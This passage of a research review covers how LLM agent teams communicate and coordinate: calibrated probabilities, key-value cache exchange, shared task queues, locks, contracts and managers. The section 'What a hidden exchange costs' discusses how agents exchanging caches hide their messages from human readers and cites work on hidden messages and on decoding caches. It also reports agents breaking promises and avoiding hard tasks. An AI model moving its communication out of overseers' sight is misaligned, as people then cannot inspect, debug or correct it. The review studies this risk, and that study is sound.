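The partner can infer what an agent saw from the probability it states only if that probability is accurate. Suppose the first two coins are heads, so Bob should say 0.85, but he hedges by moving halfway towards 0.5 and says 0.675. Alice knows an honest Bob would say either 0.55 or 0.85. His number is closer to 0.55, so she wrongly concludes that his coin is tails. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often things happen, so an agent that says 70% is right about 70% of the time.

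Shi and colleagues tested this on the maze task in which each of two agents sees half the map. The agents exchanged four messages before each step, and one wrong step ended the run. The test used 30 mazes, each with a single correct path, and included ten runs of each maze.

GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano did no better, and sometimes did worse, when they stated probabilities in words than when they named only a move. GPT-4.1 mini did slightly better. Shi and colleagues then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each stated probability, using that number and the partner's previous one. The corrections at least doubled every model's average success rate after four rounds.

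Some of that improvement has little to do with communication. The mazes start at the top left and end at the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano, a crude rule that replaced every preference for up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the network. For GPT-5, the network did slightly better than the rule after several rounds, so it had apparently learned something more.

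Shi and colleagues also let GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 nano send each other their full responses, and success fell almost to zero. This is weaker evidence against natural language than it looks. An agent's whole map is only 36 symbols, and GPT-5.4 nano solves more than 85% of the mazes when it sees the complete map, so a pair that sent each other their maps could probably have done much better. In the original maze study, pairs of GPT-4.1 mini also almost always failed, but pairs of GPT-5 almost always succeeded in plain English.

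### Passing on the working state

The fourth step of the argument has led to systems in which agents communicate without words. Most of these systems use the attention cache (also called the key-value or KV cache), which is the model's working record of everything it has read so far. As a model reads, each layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token, and the model uses these vectors to compute later tokens.

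Zou and colleagues' system, LatentMAS, passes this record along a chain of four agents called the planner, critic, refiner and solver. All four run the same model.

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
2. Normally the model would now turn its last vector into a word. LatentMAS instead feeds the vector back in as the next input, after multiplying it by a fixed matrix that converts output vectors into the form the model expects as input. It repeats this up to 80 times, so the planner "thinks" without writing anything.
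3. The software copies the planner's cache from every layer, covering both the question and the unwritten thoughts.
4. It places the copy in front of the critic's own cache, and the critic continues as if it had processed all of that itself.
5. The critic and the refiner do the same for the next agent, and the solver writes the answer in words.

LatentMAS needs no training. Over nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, medicine and programming, it was on average 2.8% more accurate than a team with the same four roles whose agents pass on their reasoning as text. It was also about four times as fast and produced 71% fewer output tokens.

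*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects two different models by training a network, called a fuser, to convert one model's cache into a form the other can use and merge the two caches. In its text baseline, the first model writes an analysis of the question and the second reads it before answering. In the table, the LatentMAS examples use Qwen3-14B and give times for a whole run, while the Cache-to-Cache examples link two Qwen models with about half a billion parameters each and give times per question.

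| System and questions | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with caches | Time with text | Time with caches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, school mathematics | 93.8% | 95.2% | 3,729 s | 1,952 s |
| LatentMAS, medical exam | 80.3% | 80.7% | 4,142 s | 1,420 s |
| LatentMAS, programming | 81.1% | 86.5% | 4,062 s | 1,285 s |
| Cache-to-Cache, general knowledge | 41.0% | 42.9% | 1.52 s | 0.40 s |
| Cache-to-Cache, science | 49.5% | 54.5% | 1.00 s | 0.36 s |

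The time savings are large because writing is slow. It is less clear that the gains in accuracy come from communication. Averaged over four tests, the receiving model in Cache-to-Cache scored 37.0% alone, 42.6% with text and about 48% with the fuser. But when Fu and colleagues trained a fuser to link the model to a copy of itself, it scored 46.4%. A copy that reads the same question has no information the original lacks, so about 9.5 of the 11 points did not require a second model. The fuser was also trained on half a million examples, while the models communicating by text had no extra training.

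### Swapping the messages

In both systems, every agent sees the whole question, so no agent has to find out what another has. A cache may help just by giving the receiver more computation to build on. Delivering a cache that the sender made for a different question could test this, similar to the placebo channel that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried with text.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, did this with LatentMAS. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, messages raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B by 15 points. Messages about the wrong problem raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points came from content about the right problem. On school mathematics, wrong messages lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and the right content added back 5.2, so messages lowered accuracy by one point overall. With the larger Qwen3-8B, wrong messages raised accuracy on school mathematics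 and the right content lowered it.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, found even less on standard questions. For three sizes of Qwen3, the difference between right and wrong caches was smaller than 2.8 points, a figure taken from the gain Zou and colleagues reported. On medical questions, filling the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver needed a well-formed cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache was about.

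Cheng and colleagues then gave only the sender a list of four made-up names, each of which "keeps" a made-up word, and asked the receiver who kept a given word. With Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered correctly in all 1,500 trials when it had the sender's cache. When it had the cache of an irrelevant list, it was right about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. So caches can carry private facts, and the receiver uses them.

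Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing holdings. But the receiver was also right every time when the researchers put the same list in its prompt as ordinary text. They included this condition to check that the task was solvable, not to compare media, but it shows that the text was enough. With another model, Mistral-Nemo, accuracy was about 85% with the cache and almost 100% with the text. Cheng and colleagues also tried the fuser that Fu and colleagues released, and found no sign that it transferred facts about the particular example.

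The best result for caches with divided information comes from *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026). Two agents each read a mix of irrelevant documents and one of the two documents needed to answer a question, before the question was asked. A third agent, running a different model, then had to answer it. With 8-billion-parameter readers and a 4-billion-parameter answerer, the answer was exactly right 56.0% of the time when the readers passed on their caches, compared with 23.8% when they forwarded the documents as text and 35.9% when all the raw documents were put in one prompt.

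In both text conditions, the answerer had every word of the documents, so no information was lost by using language. The small model was bad at using so much text, and the caches let it benefit from a larger model's reading. That helps teams that have to read long documents. A useful comparison would be how well the larger model does when it answers from the text itself.

None of these experiments tested activity information or interference, since the agents answered questions and had no furnace to share or files to overwrite. Timing may still matter when agents communicate without words. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the timing of a hidden message can matter more than the number of message rounds.

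### Three different limits

Arguments about language tend to run together what it can express, what it costs in tokens and time, and what models choose to write.

One short sentence is enough to list an agent's inventory or name the owner of a file. "Bob has the sugar cane" would have been enough for Andy, and the Jinja pair also needed only a sentence, so the limits of language don't explain why the agents didn't write these sentences. Language is more limiting when an agent has to describe something unfamiliar, like the symbols on COMMA's keypad. Fu and colleagues give the example of a programming agent whose vague instruction leads a writing agent to insert text in the wrong place, though the programming agent could have identified the right place by quoting the line before it.

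Writing time is a real limit for long messages. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, a text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, of which the sender spent 1,312 writing 80 tokens. Merging the caches took 90 milliseconds. But a sentence about sugar cane is about as quick to write as any message, and writing time didn't stop the Jinja agents from writing at length.

The remaining possible limit is what models choose to write. Sharing caches could help here, because the sender passes on everything it has read and doesn't have to guess what its partner needs. Forwarding a full text log has the same advantage, but the receiver has to process it again. Neither would help if the sender lacked the information, as Bob apparently did with the sugar cane. A cache also captures only one moment, so two cooks who exchange caches while both are walking to the furnace still have to settle who uses it first.

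### What a hidden exchange costs

Caches are much bigger than text. A 1,000-token conversation is a few kilobytes as text and about 147 megabytes as a Qwen3-8B cache at the usual precision. Sending that much may be acceptable inside one data centre but not between companies. Some newer systems send less. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends only one layer of the cache.

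Different models also store their caches in different forms. LatentMAS uses the same model for every agent, as does the system in *Agent Primitives* (2026). *Think Before You Speak* (2026) presents a method that works across models of different sizes, but their caches must have the same dimensions, and the experiments used only models that split text into tokens in the same way. The paper leaves transfer from Qwen to Llama for future work. Fu and colleagues link Qwen models to Llama and Gemma models, but each fuser connects one sender to one receiver, so five different models would need 20 fusers for every model to reach every other. Programmers who use Claude or GPT through a paid service usually can't see the model's cache, so agents from different companies generally have to use text.

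The larger problem is that people can't read the exchange. Khatua and colleagues found broken promises, and White and colleagues found the sugar cane mix-up, by reading what the agents had written to each other. If the agents had exchanged caches, the researchers would have seen only the actions and the final result. Zhou and colleagues accept that this is a serious drawback and suggest keeping natural language so that people can inspect and debug the system, but Fu and colleagues mention the lack of readable text as a possible privacy benefit.

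Researchers may be able to recover some of the content. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026), a method called CLR identified with 99.5% accuracy private facts in caches passed between two Qwen3-4B agents. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted those facts, but someone investigating a failed kitchen run would first have to guess that the problem was the sugar cane.

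## Shared records, ownership and managers in place of conversation

If a team does better when a written record or fixed rule replaces part of its conversation, the conversation was probably failing to provide what the replacement provides. Developers of coding agents have run many tests of this kind, mostly to improve their teams. They have replaced messages about who has what and who is doing what with shared lists, and have used locks and separate copies of the code instead of warnings about interference. They have also used software to check promises and managers to decide what workers would otherwise negotiate. Most systems combine several of these changes, so the most informative experiments add or remove one at a time.

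### A list of who is doing what

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeLM, a system whose agents share two records. One is a task queue that shows each piece of work, its owner, and whether it is open, claimed or done. The first agent to claim an item gets it, and no agent can hold more than one unfinished claim. The other record is a log of short notes, with optional file attachments, on findings, failed approaches and finished work. Nobody can edit an old note, so an agent that finds a mistake adds a new note. Each agent submits its own complete solution, copying in its partners' files where they help.

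Mao and colleagues tested pairs of agents on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of jobs that agents do by typing commands into a computer. They then removed one part of the system at a time. The table gives each version's speed relative to a single agent.

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, full system | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Agents can't see who is working on what | 0.87 | 0.82 |
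| Agents share results only after finishing a task | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Direct messages instead of the shared log | 1.09 | 1.03 |

Without activity information, two agents were slower than one. They tended to claim overlapping work and notice only after both had worked on it. In one run with the full system, four agents were designing an optical device, and two began adjusting the same widths and positions. One saw the other's claim, stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design.

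Accuracy depended much less on the records than speed did. One GPT-6 Astra agent solved 71.7% of the tasks and a pair solved 85.0%. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 81.7% and 93.3%. Removing any one part lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 points, or about two of the 60 submissions. So pairs that relied on direct messages were still more accurate than a single agent, but hardly any faster. This may be because each agent builds a whole solution, so one that misses a partner's finding can still rediscover it, which takes time. Agents that each write half of a program can't recover as easily.

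Mao and colleagues chose tasks that took a single GPT-6 Astra agent between 15 minutes and an hour. This choice may favor the team over a single agent, but it doesn't affect the comparisons between versions of DeLM.

Reading the records accounted for 2% to 4% of spending on Opus 5.5 and 8% to 18% of spending on GPT-6 Astra. Records also go out of date, and in 80% of runs an agent copied a partner's file and later had to copy a newer version. Teams of four were faster than pairs but usually less accurate. Mao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to each solution containing more of the partners' work, so that one faulty file could spoil several submissions.

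AgentRadio keeps the conversation between agents and delivers messages in the background. In tests by Ren and colleagues, a single Opus 4.6 agent correctly answered 32.3% of questions about large programs, and four agents that split up each question and worked separately answered 39.5%. Discussing how to split the question and reviewing each other's findings raised the four agents' accuracy to 51.6%, and background delivery raised it further to 62.1%.

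The full system cost $19.45 per question, and one agent cost $2.96. Ren and colleagues also ran a single agent six times on the whole set, for nearly the same money as the full system, and its best run scored 37.9%. Combining the six answers to each question might have done better, but it would have needed another 24 points to match the full system.

Background messages can also distract agents. With them, agents met 47 grading criteria that they had missed without them, but failed 23 that they had met. Changing how messages are delivered also doesn't help when no agent has found the necessary fact. On a question about Grafana, a program for displaying data, no agent worked out that certain things do not happen automatically, so the team failed the same four criteria with either kind of delivery.

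### Locks and separate copies

A list can show that Andy is using the furnace, but it doesn't stop Jill from using it. A lock does, because only one agent can hold it at a time. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tried locks with a team of equal agents. The agents kept a shared file of who was doing what, and had to lock it before claiming a task.

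Twenty agents slowed down to the output of two or three. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others failed while holding it. Some changed the file without locking it at all. Suppose that an agent holds the lock for a fraction h of the time it spends on each task. Since only one agent can hold it at a time, the team's speed is at most

1/h times that of one agent

If waiting for the lock was the only delay, output equal to that of two or three agents means h was between a third and a half. Claiming a task should take only a moment, so the agents must have held the lock much longer than they needed to.

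Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. They could see from the file who was doing what, but no agent was responsible for the hard parts.

DeLM avoids some of the trouble with locks. The software enforces the claims, and each claim covers one task, so agents can work on the other tasks. If the owner stops without finishing, an agent that needs the result can build it in its own copy.

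Separate copies of the code also prevent agents from overwriting each other's changes while they work. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested how much this adds to telling agents not to interfere with each other. In their CAID system, a manager divides a project among agents called engineers. In one version, the engineers shared one copy of the code, and the manager assigned them different files and warned them not to interfere. In the other, each engineer had its own copy, and the manager merged the finished work. The table shows the average scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

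| Condition | Writing Python libraries | Reproducing research papers |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1% | 57.2% |
| Engineers told to keep apart | 56.1% | 55.5% |
| Engineers with separate copies | 59.1% | 63.3% |

Engineers who had only instructions beat a single agent at writing libraries, where the existing files show how to divide the work. A research paper has no such files, so the manager had to guess where one engineer's work would end and another's begin, and these engineers did slightly worse than a single agent.

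Separate copies can't be the whole remedy, because the agents in CooperBench had them too and still did badly. In CAID, one manager sees the whole project and holds back any part that depends on unfinished work. If a merge fails, the engineer who submitted the code has to fetch the latest version, fix the conflict and submit again. CooperBench's agents could not revise their code after the merge. In ParallACT, naming an owner for the contested code was associated with far fewer merge conflicts, but this also requires somebody to know which code two agents will both need.

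### Promises that software can check

Agents in CooperBench often broke their promises or ignored what their partners had told them, and locks and separate copies don't prevent either problem. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent both. Its agents build a Python library from a written description and can't send each other ordinary messages. Instead, they fill in structured records called artifacts, and the software that runs the agents acts on these records.

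Commitments go into contracts, which work as follows:

1. A leader agent plans the library's modules (its separate files), lists which depend on which, and gives each module one owner.
2. The owner records a contract for its module, giving the names of its functions and classes, the inputs they take and what they return.
3. The software creates placeholder files with those names, so the other workers can write code that refers to the module before it exists.
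4. When the owner submits the finished module, the software compares it with the contract without running it. If there is a definite mismatch, it rejects the module and reports what is wrong. The owner then has to fix the code or revise the contract.
5. If the owner revises the contract, the software notifies every worker that has registered as using the changed part. Those workers can't finish until they have read the new version.

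Findings go into separate notes. If one worker discovers that the function `getUserProfile` returns nothing for an unknown user, it records this in a note attached to the function. When another worker opens that code, the software shows the note with it. The first worker doesn't have to guess who needs the fact, and the second doesn't have to remember an earlier message. Workers can also attach a small test to a note, and the software rejects the note if the test disproves it.

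Xue and colleagues compared this system with a single agent and two other teams of three workers. One team exchanged free-form messages. In the other, which follows CAID's design, the workers had separate copies and a manager merged their code. All three teams had the same plan and division of work. The results are averages over five models and three benchmarks.

| Condition | Tests passed |
|---|---|
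| One agent | 47% |
| Team with free-form messages | 41% |
| Team with separate copies and a manager | 48% |
| Team with artifacts | 52% |

The team that used free-form messages did worse than a single agent, and the team that used artifacts did better. Both teams shared a workspace in the same way, so the difference comes from replacing messages with artifacts and the checks built on them. The team that used artifacts also took 16.5% less time than the team that used messages and 24.9% less than the team with a manager.

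The team's advantage over a single agent is less certain. With Opus 4.8, the strongest model on most of the tests, the single agent passed 71% of the tests on one benchmark and the team passed 70%. On another, the single agent passed 65% and the team passed 68%. The team also used 46% more tokens on average. Xue and colleagues point out that single agents nearly always stopped before reaching their limit, so a higher limit wouldn't have helped them. But the researchers didn't compare the team with several independent attempts by a single agent.

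In a team whose agents exchanged free-form messages, about half of the tokens went on problems that sharing a finding or agreeing on a design might have prevented. Over 104 tasks, the agents used 26.8% of their tokens to rediscover what another agent had already found, and another 22.2% to rewrite code because two agents had made incompatible decisions. A language model identified these cases, and the researchers agreed with all 50 that they checked.

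Xue and colleagues added the parts of AECP one at a time but reported only the effect on tokens, so it is unclear which part improved the code. The team with a manager used 12.3 million tokens per task. Sharing a workspace and findings cut this to 9.2 million, and adding contracts cut it to 8.0 million. The workers used both the findings and the contracts. The software found a broken contract in 54% of tasks, and a language model judged that workers had used 36% of the findings they received. But no team had both these artifacts and ordinary messages, so the experiment doesn't show that agents are better off without conversation.

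The contract check is also limited to what software can detect without running the code. It compares the names and order of a function's inputs but not their default values, so it would not have caught the Jinja pair's mistake. It would also miss the outdated prices in Xia and colleagues' example, where every function had the right form.

A contract also protects only the workers registered as using it and covers only what its owner wrote down, so someone still has to foresee where two pieces of code will interact.

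### What a manager has to know

A manager can make those decisions for the whole team, but it has to understand the work well enough to divide it. In two runs by Geng and Neubig, a manager divided the work on minitorch, a small machine-learning library, differently. In one, it assigned an engineer to `autodiff.py`, which many other parts depend on, and the team passed 34.3% of the tests. In the other, it never assigned that file to anyone, and the team passed 8.7%, compared with 17.4% for a single agent.

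A manager may also have too much to track. CAID's score for writing libraries rose when the team grew from two engineers to four, but fell with eight. Geng and Neubig attribute the fall partly to more conflicts between closely related files and partly to the manager losing track of who was doing what. The manager merges one piece of work at a time. A team of four engineers took more than twice as long as a single Claude agent and cost over four times as much.

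Mao and colleagues, who were comparing commercial tools with their own system, found a similar problem with the managers built into those tools. In one task, the main Claude Code agent spent 73% of its time waiting for the agents it had delegated work to. On ten long programming tasks, telling Claude Code to delegate lowered its success rate from 71.7% to 50.0%. Many of the failures happened because the main agent held back the final code while it waited for the others or asked for more reviews. The same instruction had little effect on the success rate of OpenAI's Codex, so delegation isn't always so harmful.

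Cursor solved most of its coordination problems by splitting up the manager's job. Planners look for work to do, create tasks, and can hand part of the planning to additional planners. Each worker completes one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, another agent judges whether to continue. Lin also reports that Cursor tried an agent responsible for quality and conflicts, then removed it because it slowed things down more than it helped; the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

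### Hundreds of agents on one program

Cursor used this arrangement to build a web browser. The agents ran for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Lin writes that hundreds of workers added code to the same branch with few conflicts. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes the company's chief executive saying the browser "kind of works". Cursor didn't publish a comparison with one agent or a smaller team, so its account shows that such a large team can make progress, but not how much the extra agents added.

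*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison, with up to 1,024 equal agents and no manager. Each agent posts a claim on a shared board, builds that part in its own copy, merges it into the main version and posts a summary. The software adds new posts to the results of the other agents' next tool calls, so they don't have to remember to check the board, whereas agents in Silo-Bench had to remember to check the shared file. If two claims overlap, the agents resolve the overlap by direct message.

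The agents had six hours to rebuild a program by running the original and copying its behaviour, without seeing its code. On the five hardest programs in the ProgramBench benchmark, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, while teams of 8, 32 and 128 passed 20.7%, 26.5% and 28.8%. For one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

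These tasks are fairly easy to divide. The score is the share of tests passed, so an agent that gets one feature wrong usually loses only the tests for that feature, whereas in CooperBench one broken feature fails the whole pair. Zhan and colleagues also let their agents choose what to work on, and told them that they didn't need to synchronise their code with others while writing it. To reduce competition for the same parts, the researchers started only one agent every 30 seconds in the first hour, so later agents could see what earlier ones had claimed.

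Some coordination was still necessary. In gromacs, a program for simulating molecules, agents announced a common interface and separately wrote commands that fitted it. In FFmpeg, which processes video, one agent switched to different work after discussing an overlap. With 128 agents, some began choosing reviewers with relevant experience. These examples show what the agents could do, but not how much the board or the messages helped, because Zhan and colleagues didn't test the system without either one.

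The gains were also small for the number of agents added. Using 1,024 agents instead of one raised the pandoc score by a factor of 1.6, and eight agents scored barely higher than one on average. Mao and colleagues ran four agents on pandoc with Claude Opus 5.5 and reached 50.0% in two hours, close to what 128 agents had reached in six hours. The models were different, so this doesn't show that DeLM is the better system, but it does show that scores can depend heavily on things other than the number of agents.

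Cursor's equal agents avoided hard tasks, whereas Zhan and colleagues' equal agents kept making progress. The models, instructions and tasks all differed, so it is hard to say why. One plausible reason is that rebuilding a program involves many separate requirements, each of which earns points, so small, safe changes tend to raise the score.

### When a team beats one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared teams and single agents on equal budgets. A team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and way of organising the agents. Besides the single agent, there were four kinds of team: agents that work separately and pool their results, agents that debate as equals, workers with a coordinator, and workers that have a coordinator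 but can also talk to each other.

This table shows the change in average score, relative to a single agent, for the worst and best kinds of team. The figures come from the preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025).

| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on websites | −35% | +9% |
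| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line jobs | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Minecraft crafting | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. The crafting tasks contain little work to divide. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although all three could see everything. The first two did nothing useful, and the messages used up steps. In White and colleagues' crafting tasks, the agents held different materials, so they had to cooperate.

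Kim and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did alone. In their preprint, they report that extra agents were unlikely to improve the score once a single agent scored above about 45%. This rule was right for 94% of the combinations they used to check it, all from the command-line and software tasks. In the published version, they call it a practical rule rather than a universal principle.

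Some of this pattern follows from the single-agent scores. A single agent scored 34.9% on financial analysis, which left room for an 81% relative improvement. It scored 56.8% on crafting, where the same improvement would have put the team's score above 100%. When a single agent already does a task well, its partners also have fewer mistakes to correct.

The limit may also depend on how the agents coordinate. In Mao and colleagues' tests, one Opus 5.5 agent solved 81.7% of the command-line tasks and a pair solved 93.3%, at a slightly lower total cost. The single agent's score was already well above the 45% limit, though the tests covered only ten tasks. Kim and colleagues' teams communicated by passing messages and had no task queue or shared log, so the limit may fit teams that coordinate by conversation better than teams in general.

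Teams also lost more from coordinating when tasks involved many tools, which Kim and colleagues attribute to each member having too little of the budget left to use the tools well. Xue and colleagues saw a similar effect with easy programming tasks, where a single agent did best. When they let the leader choose the team's size, it chose a single worker for 39 of 104 tasks. Average time fell by 19%, and the score didn't change.

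All of this helps someone who can choose between one agent and several. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, every agent could reach the same information, so using a team was always optional. That choice doesn't exist when separate programmers each give their own agent a request.

### What message standards settle

Companies and researchers have also tried to improve communication by standardising the messages. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares nine open-source protocols for doing this on who an agent can talk to, what kinds of data it can send, whether the software keeps track of the conversation, how agents find each other, and how flexible the message format is.

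In the early 1990s, a language called KQML labelled messages between programs by their purpose, such as "ask" or "tell". Its successor, FIPA ACL, gave every message separate fields for the sender, the receiver and the content. These labels let programs by different developers exchange messages without a special connection for each pair, and today's protocols do the same for language-model agents. Today's protocols don't all work together, and Sander and colleagues expect several to remain in use because no single one is likely to be versatile, efficient and easy to adopt at once.

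A protocol leaves agents to decide what to put in the content field. With FIPA ACL, Andy's message about the sugar cane would have named Andy as the sender, Jill as the receiver and "request" as the purpose. Jill would have received a correctly formatted message, but the protocol would not have shown that Bob had the sugar cane.
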